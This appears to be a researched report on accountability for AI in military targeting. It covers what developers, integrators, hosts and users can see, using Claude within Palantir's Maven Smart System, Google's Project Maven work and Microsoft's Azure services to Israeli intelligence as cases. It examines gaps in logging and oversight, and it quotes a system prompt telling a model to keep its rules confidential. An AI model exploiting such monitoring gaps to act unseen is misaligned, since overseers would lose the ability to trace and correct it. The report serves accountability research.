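# Who can see what an AI model does in a military targeting system: developer, integrator and end user

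## The parties between an AI model and a strike, and what each can see

Armed forces have begun to use general-purpose AI models, the kind behind consumer chatbots, to sort intelligence and help choose targets. They rarely get these models directly from the companies that trained them. In the main case on the public record, the US military used Claude, a model trained by Anthropic, inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Palantir connected the model to military data, and military staff used the system on secret networks. Each of the three could see part of what the system did. Anyone investigating why it gave a wrong answer therefore has to gather information from several organisations, some of which may not have the records or the right to share them.

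Most research on AI supply chains concerns civilian products, whose chains are similar to military ones. Even for civilian products, the evidence is thin. The review of earlier work in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that documentation of who supplies whom lags behind the theory.

### Language models and the software around them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on web pages, books, code and other writing. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn any input into probabilities for what comes next. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that, in the final step, Claude's software calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, leaving out the least likely. The same question can therefore produce different answers. The weights also contain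 no readable rule that an engineer could point to as the reason for an answer. Militaries have used computer-vision models for longer than LLMs, and developers often train those models on narrower material to pick out objects in imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The text that goes into a model is a prompt. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product's builder adds to every user's question and that takes priority over it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cooking assistant whose system prompt calls for healthy recipes, so a user who asks what to cook gets healthy recipes but never sees the instruction. The developer's instructions come first, followed by those of each company that builds on the model, and a company can usually read only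 its own.

The same researchers tested whether placement matters by giving six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six produced more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. The study did not involve military tasks, so it does not measure how large such an effect would be in a targeting system. It does show that text the user cannot see may change an answer in ways the user cannot detect.

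Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes a model's weights by training it further on specialised examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data to make assistants for attorneys. OpenAI supplies the base model and the computing, and the firms supply the data and the expertise, so a full account of how either fine-tuned model was made would need information from both OpenAI and the firm.

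LLMs can also operate other software. In a tool call, the model outputs text in a fixed format, which the surrounding program treats as an instruction, such as to search a database or query a map. The program then feeds the result back into the model. An agent is a model running in a loop of such calls, in which each output determines what the software does next. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that with agents the sequence of components is determined during each run. A diagram of the system drawn beforehand may not match what happened, and an investigator then depends on the log, the stored record of inputs, outputs and events. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose but have not tested a military log that would record the model used and its version, the prompts, any rules that the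 request triggered, human interventions and the outcome of the action.

### From a detection to a strike

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, gives the steps that such a system has to fit into. In deliberate targeting, staff have time to put a target into a plan. Sensors or analysts find a possible target, and analysts establish what and where it is. A military unit then nominates it for attack, with supporting evidence, and intelligence agencies vet that evidence. Staff next validate the target by checking whether it still matters to the campaign and whether an attack on it would comply with the law of war. Military lawyers, called judge advocates, advise on that law and on the rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how forces may fight. Candidates that pass go onto a target list or a restricted list, and a separate list covers things that forces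 may not strike at all. Staff rank the targets, and the joint force commander approves the ranking in whole or in part. Units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results.

Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late to be included in the plan. The doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The checks against the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians all take place in the "target" step, which the U.S. Air Force describes as possibly the longest. Yet all six steps may have to be finished within minutes, and the doctrine recommends running steps in parallel to save time. If the aircraft that finds a target can also attack it, the last steps before the strike may go ahead without a lengthy approval process.

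A language model can contribute well before anyone approves a strike. A former Maven official cited by CSIS said LLMs can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, look for patterns over time and help analysts develop courses of action. The doctrine also gives strike planners access to the nominating unit's reasoning about why the target matters. If a model drafted part of that reasoning, an error could reach people who never saw the prompt or the source documents.

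### The chain of parties and three kinds of visibility

Knowledge about such a system comes in three kinds. Visibility into the model means knowing how the developer trained and tested it, how it tends to behave, and why. Visibility into the system means knowing the prompts, data sources, tools and settings that surround the model. Visibility into use means knowing what people ask the model in operations and what they do with the answers. The parties hold these kinds of knowledge as follows.

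| Party | Contribution | What it would ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains and tests the model; writes the usage policy, the contractual list of forbidden uses | The model: training, test results, known weaknesses |
| Host | Runs the model on its computers, in a commercial cloud or a government data centre | Traffic through its machines, though often without permission to read it |
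| Integrator | Connects the model to data, tools and screens and delivers the working system | The system: prompts, data feeds, settings, versions |
| Military programme office | Sets requirements, pays, and accepts the product | Contracts, test reports, some of the system's design |
| Analyst | Questions the model, checks its answers, prepares nominations | Use, at first hand, on one screen |
| Legal adviser | Advises on whether an attack would be lawful | The target file, and whatever the adviser asks for |
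| Commander | Approves or refuses the strike | The recommendation and a summary of the evidence |

Neumann and Singh write that a party can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe all of them together. "End user" is a loose term for the same reason. It can mean the analyst who typed the question or the commander who has the authority to strike, and the analyst knows more about the exchange with the model.

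In practice, the roles in the table do not always belong to separate companies. One company may fill several roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. In military systems, many companies tend to share a role. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, counted at least 21 software and AI companies that helped develop Maven with one US Army corps, and her interviews suggested there might have been as many as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought these companies into the programme and sometimes removed them. It also acted as a systems integrator, so "the integrator" can mean more than one firm.

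### A civilian fault that took weeks to trace

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, began complaining that its answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Customers who connected to the model directly were unaffected.

The company had first lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons before it answers. Later in March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning from a session once, after an hour of inactivity. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, so the model continued working while repeatedly losing the record of why it had started. In April, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm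 from that line. After the complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to measure their effect, and found that scores on one test had fallen by 3%.

A user in those weeks would have noticed that the assistant was forgetful but could not have known why. An engineer with only the weights would have tested the model and found nothing wrong. Someone who knew only the prompts and settings would have had little reason to suspect a problem, since the reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Anthropic had the model, the product and the users' complaints within one company, yet it took more than a week to find the cause of that bug and until April 20 to undo all three changes. In a military chain, access to these is split among different organisations, and contracts and security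 rules limit what their staff may tell each other.

### Secrecy, opacity and classified networks

An explanation may be missing because of secrecy, where somebody knows the answer but is not allowed to give it, or because of opacity, where nobody can explain the output, whatever their access. Neumann and Singh use "opacity" for any party's limited view of the chain, which does not distinguish between the two. A court order, a security clearance or a better contract can end secrecy, but only testing and research can resolve opacity, and sometimes neither does.

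Secrecy has both military and commercial sources. Probasco left out the details of Maven because it was an operational military system. Neumann and colleagues quote a system prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to its customers, which tells the model not to reveal its rules because they are confidential. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that suppliers withhold what they know about risks, most likely for confidentiality. It also lists two possibilities that no disclosure rule would fix. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from combining several suppliers' parts and appear only once the customer starts to use them.

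One fault in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem was nearly opaque even to engineers with full access. A hidden error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made the software drop the most probable next word. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers found the cause, but they could not reproduce the fault on one of the models they suspected, so they withdrew the change there as a precaution.

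One company's secrecy can also look like opacity to those further down the supply chain. A company that builds on someone else's model cannot probe it as it could its own, so it has to base its explanations on those the supplier provides. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) shows how such explanations can become less and less reliable. Publishing the weights would solve at most part of the problem because, as Neumann and Singh observe, an outsider could then examine the model and still know nothing about the software around it.

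Classified networks add to the secrecy and also remove the usual ways a developer learns that something is wrong. With commercial customers, a developer can draw on complaints, examples of bad answers and the thumbs-down button. Anthropic says such reports helped it isolate its 2025 faults, but that its privacy rules slowed the work by restricting engineers' access to conversations users had not submitted as feedback. So developers have only a partial view even of commercial use. A classified network has no connection to the internet, and a complaint typed inside it does not reach the developer unless someone with the authority to do so carries it out. The complaint may be useless without the secret documents the model was working from, which most of the developer's engineers are not cleared to read. How much a developer still learns, through cleared staff or the integrator, depends on the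 arrangements in each case.

### Four questions for each case

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) uses a definition of accountability from earlier work, which requires a forum that can question an actor, pass judgment and impose consequences. Accountability also requires records of the whole process, including the human steps. For an AI model in a targeting system, this raises four questions: what could each party observe, what record existed, who could ask about it, and who could stop or change the system?

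An analyst may notice a wrong answer that no log recorded, and a log may hold thousands of prompts that nobody has read. A record may also have gaps that its owner cannot fill. Wei and Shu describe a military operator who can see a supplier's model only through its documentation and outputs, and who may be unable to reconstruct why it refused or altered an answer at a critical moment.

The right to ask questions depends more on rank, contract, clearance and law than on technical skill. A commander can question an analyst, and a programme office can question an integrator as far as the contract allows. A developer that suspects a breach of its usage policy may have to ask a customer who has no duty to answer.

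The parties also have different powers to intervene. A commander can reject a target nomination but cannot correct the model that helped produce it. An integrator can rewrite a system prompt within hours. A developer can change the next version or withdraw the service, but neither stops a strike already under way. Wei and Shu consider the developer's powers a threat because a private company could use them to limit what a state's armed forces can do. Those powers are also among the few ways a developer can enforce its usage policy once its model is running on a network it cannot see into.

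## Two earlier cases: Google's Project Maven work and Microsoft's cloud for the Israeli military

Disputes over what technology companies know about their military customers predate the use of language models in targeting. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for Project Maven that their executives had agreed to the year before. In 2025, after journalists reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company said it had been unaware of this. Google was the developer in the first case, and Microsoft was mainly a host in the second.

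### Google and Project Maven, 2017–2018

The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In a memo, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set the first task as developing software to detect and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts to them, in support of the campaign against Islamic State. According to a Pentagon news article that July, there were 38 classes of objects.

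To train a detector of this kind, people draw boxes around the vehicles, buildings and other objects in many images, and training adjusts the model until its boxes match theirs. Engineers then test it on images it has not seen and count the missed objects and false alarms. The kind of input and the permitted answers are fixed in advance, so a Google engineer with the list of classes and a sample of the footage could know most of what the model would be asked to do and measure how well it performed. Nobody can list in advance what Claude will be asked, because it takes open-ended questions inside the platform that Palantir later built for Maven.

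The Intercept reported in March 2018 that Google worked on Maven through a subcontract with ECS Federal, which made Google's involvement harder to spot from outside. Probasco describes ECS Federal as the contractor that brought companies into Maven. Some people inside Google knew who the customer was. September 2017 emails obtained by The New York Times show executives discussing how to present the deal and a senior scientist in the cloud division urging colleagues to keep AI out of any announcement.

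Most Google employees found out about the project in early 2018, when information about it spread on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo made it public on March 6. Google replied that it was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. It said the technology flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google had used a crowd-work company whose workers labelled images for the project for small payments, without knowing what the work was for.

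By early April, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned, according to Gizmodo. On June 1, Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, told staff that Google would not seek another contract when the current one expired in 2019. A week later, the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but not all military work.

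Google's engineers could observe the model, the training images and the task, but Google's assurance about non-offensive uses concerned what the military would do with the results. An analyst can use a box around a truck to count traffic or to begin a target nomination, and the software works identically in both cases. Google could truthfully say why it had built the detector, but it could not check from its own offices whether the military kept to that purpose.

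The contract, emails and training data recorded Google's work on Maven, but the employees who objected had no access to most of this material and learned a good deal from leaks. No contract gave them a right to ask about the work. They had influence because Google needed them to stay and do the work, and that influence eventually ended Google's participation. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and TensorFlow remained free for anyone to download. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025 and signed an agreement covering classified military work in 2026.

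### What Microsoft could not see in May 2025

Microsoft sells the Israeli defence ministry software, professional services, AI services such as translation, and space on its commercial cloud, Azure. In an early 2025 report carried by SecurityWeek, the Associated Press said the military used Azure to compile intelligence from mass surveillance, including phone calls and text messages, which it transcribed and translated. The military then cross-checked the results against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. The agency also cited internal Microsoft data that tied several Azure subscriptions, the accounts through which a customer rents services, to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Microsoft could therefore use its account records to identify the customer down to the individual unit.

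On May 15, 2025, Microsoft published a statement on its technology services in Israel and Gaza, following an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken the terms of service. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, focused on Microsoft's acknowledgement in the statement that it had sold the military advanced AI during the war.

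The statement also contained two admissions that weaken its main finding. Microsoft said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or devices, and that it had no view of the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Its reviews covered neither. Microsoft also said that militaries typically carry out such surveillance and operations with their own software or with products from defence suppliers. If the Associated Press described the process correctly, Azure might translate an intercepted call, and a program on an army server might then use the translation to help pick a target. Microsoft would have at most a record of the translation, so its reviews would probably find no evidence of targeting even if targeting took place.

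Microsoft had seen more of how its services were used in one special case. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, it gave the Israeli government emergency support beyond its commercial agreements to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. It could do this only if the Israeli side explained something of what each request was for. Ordinary cloud customers open a subscription, accept the terms and pay for what they use, without asking permission for each use.

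### The reporting of August 2025

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian published an investigation with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* drew on interviews with 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on internal Microsoft documents the Guardian had obtained. It described a segregated area of Azure that held audio of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Before the move to Azure, the unit could keep only the calls of tens of thousands of people it had classed as suspects.

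The leaked documents suggested that by July Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or roughly 200 million hours of audio, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The journalists could not tell how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy Microsoft's cloud services. Three anonymous intelligence sources said the unit had used its cloud-based collection to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, but the storage figures are not evidence of that.

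How much Microsoft knew is disputed. Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, met the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both sides later worked together daily on the design. According to +972 Magazine, the unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. One intelligence source said that nobody was supposed to tell executives of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the data was, but that they could easily guess because they had heard that the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the company had ever known about the surveillance of civilians or the collection of their calls. The spokesperson said that the 2021 meeting concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella attended for ten minutes.

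### A second review, from business records

Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, shared the review's findings so far with employees on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open anything the ministry had stored. They still found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

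Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, ending its use of specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The steps he announced were meant to ensure that the company's services were not used for such surveillance, but he did not say that Microsoft had proved it had occurred. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

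The limit on this review differed from the one Microsoft had described in May, which was that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. The files in Azure were on Microsoft's machines, and Smith said the company chose not to read them because of its privacy commitments to customers. Whether Microsoft could technically have read them depends on how the customer had encrypted them and who held the keys.

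The two reviews also differed in scope. In May, Microsoft was looking mainly for evidence of targeting and harm, while in August it had a specific allegation about stored phone calls, including a country and a quantity. Some of the storage records that supported the allegation were probably in Microsoft's accounts during the first review, because the documents put the total at 11,500 terabytes by July, and that much data takes time to accumulate. Without a specific allegation, heavy storage use looks like ordinary business. The September findings did not settle the question of targeting, because storage records cannot show whether a recording contributed to an airstrike.

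### The Israeli response and the effect of the cut-off

Before publication, the Israeli military's spokesperson told +972 Magazine that the military worked with civilian companies under regulated and legally supervised agreements and complied with international law. After publication, the spokesperson said that Microsoft was not working, and had never worked, with the military on storing or processing data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's account of supplying the defence ministry with cloud services, or with the storage records Microsoft found in its review. Several intelligence sources defended the project, saying it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

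The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services* reported no official comment from the military on the cut-off, but cited military officials who said Unit 8200 had backed up its data beforehand. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access* quoted a defence ministry statement that it had acted to prevent any harm. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* relayed the Guardian's report that the unit had moved its collection off the Dutch servers soon after the August article, reportedly to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Neither AWS nor the military responded to requests for comment.

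A US court case has since cast some doubt on the claim that nothing was lost. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 16, 2026) describes filings in the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the October 7 attacks. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had collected 50 recordings from two of his phone lines and given six to the FBI. According to a Shin Bet document in the filings, Israeli authorities have had no access to the originals since September 2025, because Microsoft blocked the services that held them. The defendant has asked the court to halt authentication of the six copies, and no ruling has been reported. The article comes from a small outlet and does not establish that anyone deleted the originals or that the copies are unusable.

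If the account is right, it points to a drawback of acting without reading content. Microsoft could choose which subscriptions to disable, but it could not separate recordings of crime suspects from recordings of everyone else because it had not examined the recordings.

### Developments in 2026

In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, had left after an investigation by the company's global management. Investigators had come to Israel to examine the sales department that dealt with the defence ministry, amid a claim that local managers had not been fully open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The inquiry reportedly extended to military units other than 8200. Several managers in the same part of the business also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over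 the Israeli office.

Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation and referred to its earlier announcement that Haimovich would step down, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*. JNS, again citing Globes, also reported that the ministry would probably seek to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale later in the year, and that some defence systems had already moved to Amazon and Google.

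Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June, closed the matter for the company. Covington had finished its work without changing its factual findings, and neither the law firm nor its technical advisers had opened the ministry's content. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but the summary does not report that the ministry did so. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticised the document because nobody had examined the military data and because it left out the departures in Israel.

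Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and periodic checks on whether existing work still fits its policies. It also opened a channel through which employees can report concerns about the use of its technology, anonymously if they wish. The company says it will review how it manages security clearances in certain countries outside the United States and give employees clearer guidance on them. This matters because an employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell a manager abroad.

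### How a host can act on a partial view

To bill its customers, a cloud company has to know who holds each subscription, which country the data is stored in, how much data there is and which services the customer has switched on. Correspondence about the contract also gives the company some idea of what the customer wanted. None of this shows what a file contains or what anyone does with it.

Such records are most useful when the forbidden activity is large. Recording a population's calls takes a great deal of storage, which appears on the bill. A rule against using a cloud service to choose targets would be much harder to enforce from the same records, because translating one intercepted call adds almost nothing to the bill and looks like any other translation. The same is true of a short question typed into a language model. A breach of Microsoft's rule would show up as high volume, but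 even then the company needed journalists to learn what the volume meant. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not obtain within its privacy commitments.

The host also has to be willing to act on evidence that falls short of proof. Microsoft needed only enough evidence to conclude that its terms were at risk, and could then leave the customer to show otherwise, whereas a court would want to know what was in the files. By that time Microsoft was under pressure. Employees had protested, and in July, according to +972 Magazine, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares had asked for a review of how the company monitors customers who misuse its AI. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups asked for more in a letter made public in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid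 contributing to rights abuses* (2025), calling on the company to suspend any business contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

All of these people could question Microsoft, but none could compel it to answer. The Palestinians whose calls were reportedly in the collection had no contract with anyone involved. In a 2022 legal opinion described by +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing similar legislation.

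Finally, the host must control the machines. Microsoft could shut off storage in its own data centres. An analysis in Lawfare calls this power a "kill switch" and says it gives technology companies a practical way to regulate state surveillance. Microsoft could not do the same to software already installed on the ministry's servers. The host's power also depends on its contract. Globes contrasts Microsoft with Google and Amazon, which hold the Israeli government's main cloud contract, Nimbus, and which it says have accepted extensive use of their technology by the security forces. A customer that can move its files to a host with looser terms loses a supplier and some time. If the Guardian's report of the transfer is correct, Unit 8200 had begun to move its data before Microsoft announced anything, and Microsoft could learn nothing more from its storage records once the data left.

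## Claude inside the Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System (MSS) brings the data, the analysis and the order to strike together in one product. The product has several layers, which different organisations configure, and Claude works in only one of them. These divisions can make a wrong answer harder to trace, though using a single product ought to make tracing easier than it was for Microsoft, which rented storage and services to a customer that did much of its sensitive work elsewhere.

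People use the name Maven for two things. Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left, still produces software that recognises objects in images. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform on which military staff see the software's results, combine them with other intelligence and act on them.

### From data feeds to a strike order

The lowest layer is data. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources for its version of MSS in 2024. CSIS takes that number from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and adds that, according to industry sources, it has since risen significantly. Sources for such a system include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents. Many came from equipment with its own data format, so analysts used to move between unconnected systems and compare printouts from terminals in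 different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his people had spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it.

The layer above the feeds consists of detectors, computer-vision models that search satellite and drone imagery for possible targets and put a yellow box around each one. Users can then confirm or correct the label. Several models may cover the same area. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how one Army corps receives satellite detections of missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. After a satellite passes over, one of many algorithms processes the image, and the results appear live in MSS for the whole staff. An officer who wanted to know why a particular box appeared would first have to find out which algorithm had run on that pass.

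Soldiers can often tell when a detector is doing badly, because the detection box and the picture are on the same screen. Probasco heard from soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy fell. An analyst reading a one-paragraph summary of forty documents can't check it as quickly.

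The next layer is Palantir's own platform. Its central component, which the company calls the Ontology, links datasets and models to the real things they describe, such as a building or a piece of equipment. Everything the feeds contain about one bridge can then appear together. If the software attached a report to the wrong bridge, the mistake would affect every later step. Probasco found that MSS also restricts data and changes the interface according to a user's role and clearance, so two people looking at the same target may see different evidence.

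MSS calls language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Commercial AIP customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but the choice is much narrower on classified networks. In 2026, CSIS found that Anthropic's models had so far powered the language functions of MSS.

On the last set of screens, staff match targets with weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. A recommendation algorithm can propose and rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike in the same interface and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

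### What the language model does

The most specific public description of Claude's place in MSS comes from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed. They list three tools within AIP.

Maven Threads lets users upload documents and run tasks and analyses on them. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building, testing and releasing functions that run on language models. The documents also describe a language-model library of policies for staff who decide which intelligence the United States may share with allies.

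How much users can see would depend on the tool. Someone who uploads five reports to Threads at least knows which reports the model received. When someone uses an assistant from Agent Studio, somebody else may have chosen the sources and written the standing instructions. A function made in Logic could put a figure or a short text on a dashboard, and the reader might not know that a language model produced it.

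Palantir's documents show that these tools exist, but not how often staff used them to choose targets. The company's scripted demonstrations go further into targeting. In a 2023 video, more than a year before Claude arrived, an analyst asks an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, receives possible courses of action and moves parts of the plan forward in the same window. NDTV's summary of a Wired investigation describes another demonstration, in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst questions a chatbot about it. In March 2026 Palantir showed detections from another company's AI going into MSS, where an AIP agent could answer questions about them.

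Press accounts of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, disagree about how much Claude did. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Centcom used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. In a Washington Post report excerpted on the link blog skybrian, two people familiar with the system said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A later Post article, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more cautiously described Claude as powering the American version of Maven "in part".

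Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that such reports overstate Claude's role. It points out that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing strike damage are older than any language model. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps coordinate the other models and modules, much like a sophisticated interface.

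That argument shows that Maven could produce targets without Claude, but not that Claude had no influence on the targets Maven produced in 2026. The two accounts may describe the same process. If detectors and databases supplied a thousand candidates and Claude gathered and wrote up the evidence on each, an engineer could fairly call Claude an interface, while a planner reading the list would feel that Maven and Claude had suggested the targets. A good description can also move a candidate up the list, whichever component does the ranking. Only the system's logs could show how much Claude contributed. As of March 5, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

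An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate without explaining how anyone measured it.

### How Claude reached the classified networks

Palantir became Maven's main industrial partner soon after Google left. It first worked under the contractor ECS Federal and later shared the lead with it, as the chief supplier of the interface and workflow software. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, a Reuters report in The News International.

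In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models within AIP. The models ran through Amazon SageMaker, a service for operating AI models, in an environment that Palantir maintained with support from Amazon Web Services (AWS). That environment had Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Pentagon requires for cloud systems that hold information classified up to secret.

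Under this arrangement, Palantir integrated the model and, together with AWS, hosted it. As the announcement describes it, Anthropic supplied the model but operated none of the systems around it, so any stored prompts and answers would be in Palantir's environment. Anthropic would therefore be able to see less than Microsoft could with Unit 8200, because Microsoft owned the data centres and could read its own billing records.

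Anthropic released a line of models called Claude Gov in June 2025. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* reports that some agencies already had them. The company designed the models to work with classified material, do better in languages important to national security and understand intelligence and defence subjects. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, said the company used customer feedback in building them. So the developer did get some information from end users, although customers presumably chose what to share, and the later court cases showed how little Anthropic could monitor by itself. CSIS names Claude as the model in MSS but doesn't specify whether it was Claude Gov.

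In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract to develop capabilities for national security. Anthropic already supplied the military through Palantir, and now it also had a direct agreement. A direct contract lets a developer negotiate terms with its customer, but it does not by itself give the developer access to the integrator's logs. By March 2026, according to two of the Post's sources, the combination of Claude and Maven had developed over a year into a tool used daily across most of the military.

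### One request, step by step

The following request is a reconstruction and did not come from a real operation. An intelligence analyst wants to know whether six vehicles near a river crossing belong to an air-defence unit.

MSS is known to use detectors to put boxes around vehicles in satellite images. An analyst could then open an assistant and ask in ordinary English what the vehicles are and whether recent reports mention a unit in the area. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed also support this step, because they describe assistants with access to an organisation's information.

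The following account of the next steps is mostly inferred from how commercial assistants work. AIP sends Claude the question, the assistant's standing instructions and a list of the searches it may run. Claude then uses tool calls to run searches, presumably within the analyst's clearance. After a few rounds, it writes a paragraph that concludes the vehicles are probably an air-defence battery and cites three reports.

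The analyst checks the references, changes a sentence and puts the paragraph into a target nomination. Palantir's demonstrations show users moving from an AI answer to a plan in one interface, but it is an assumption that Claude's wording goes into an actual nomination. Later, a second function condenses the day's nominations into a few lines for the commander. US Transportation Command has described such a summary for aircraft and cargo, but its use for targets is also an assumption.

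The table shows who would control and see each step. Its entries follow from the November 2024 hosting arrangement and ordinary practice with such software. A particular command may do things differently.

| Step | Who writes the instruction | Where the record would be | Who would ordinarily not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marks the vehicles | The agency or contractor that configured the detector | Image and label in MSS | Anthropic |
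| Analyst asks a question | The analyst | The assistant's history in MSS | Anthropic, the commander |
| Assistant adds standing instructions | Palantir, another contractor or someone in the military | The assistant's settings in AIP | Anthropic, the commander, often the analyst |
| Claude searches and answers | Claude generates the search commands | Palantir's environment, if it logs them | Anthropic, the commander; the analyst may see only the answer |
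| Analyst edits the answer | The analyst | The target file, perhaps without the first draft | Anthropic |
| Software condenses it for the commander | Whoever built the summary function | The function's settings and output in MSS | Anthropic; the commander sees the output but not the settings |

Suppose the person who built the assistant had limited each search to the twenty newest reports to keep it fast, and the twenty-first report identified the vehicles as a road-repair crew's. Claude would have correctly summarised the reports it received, and the analyst would have found that all three references were genuine. Even if Anthropic's engineers had somehow obtained the full prompt, they would have judged the answer reasonable. A Palantir engineer with the log could see which twenty reports the search returned but would have no reason to look for another. To find the fault, someone would have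 to know about both the limit and the missing report, but different people know about each.
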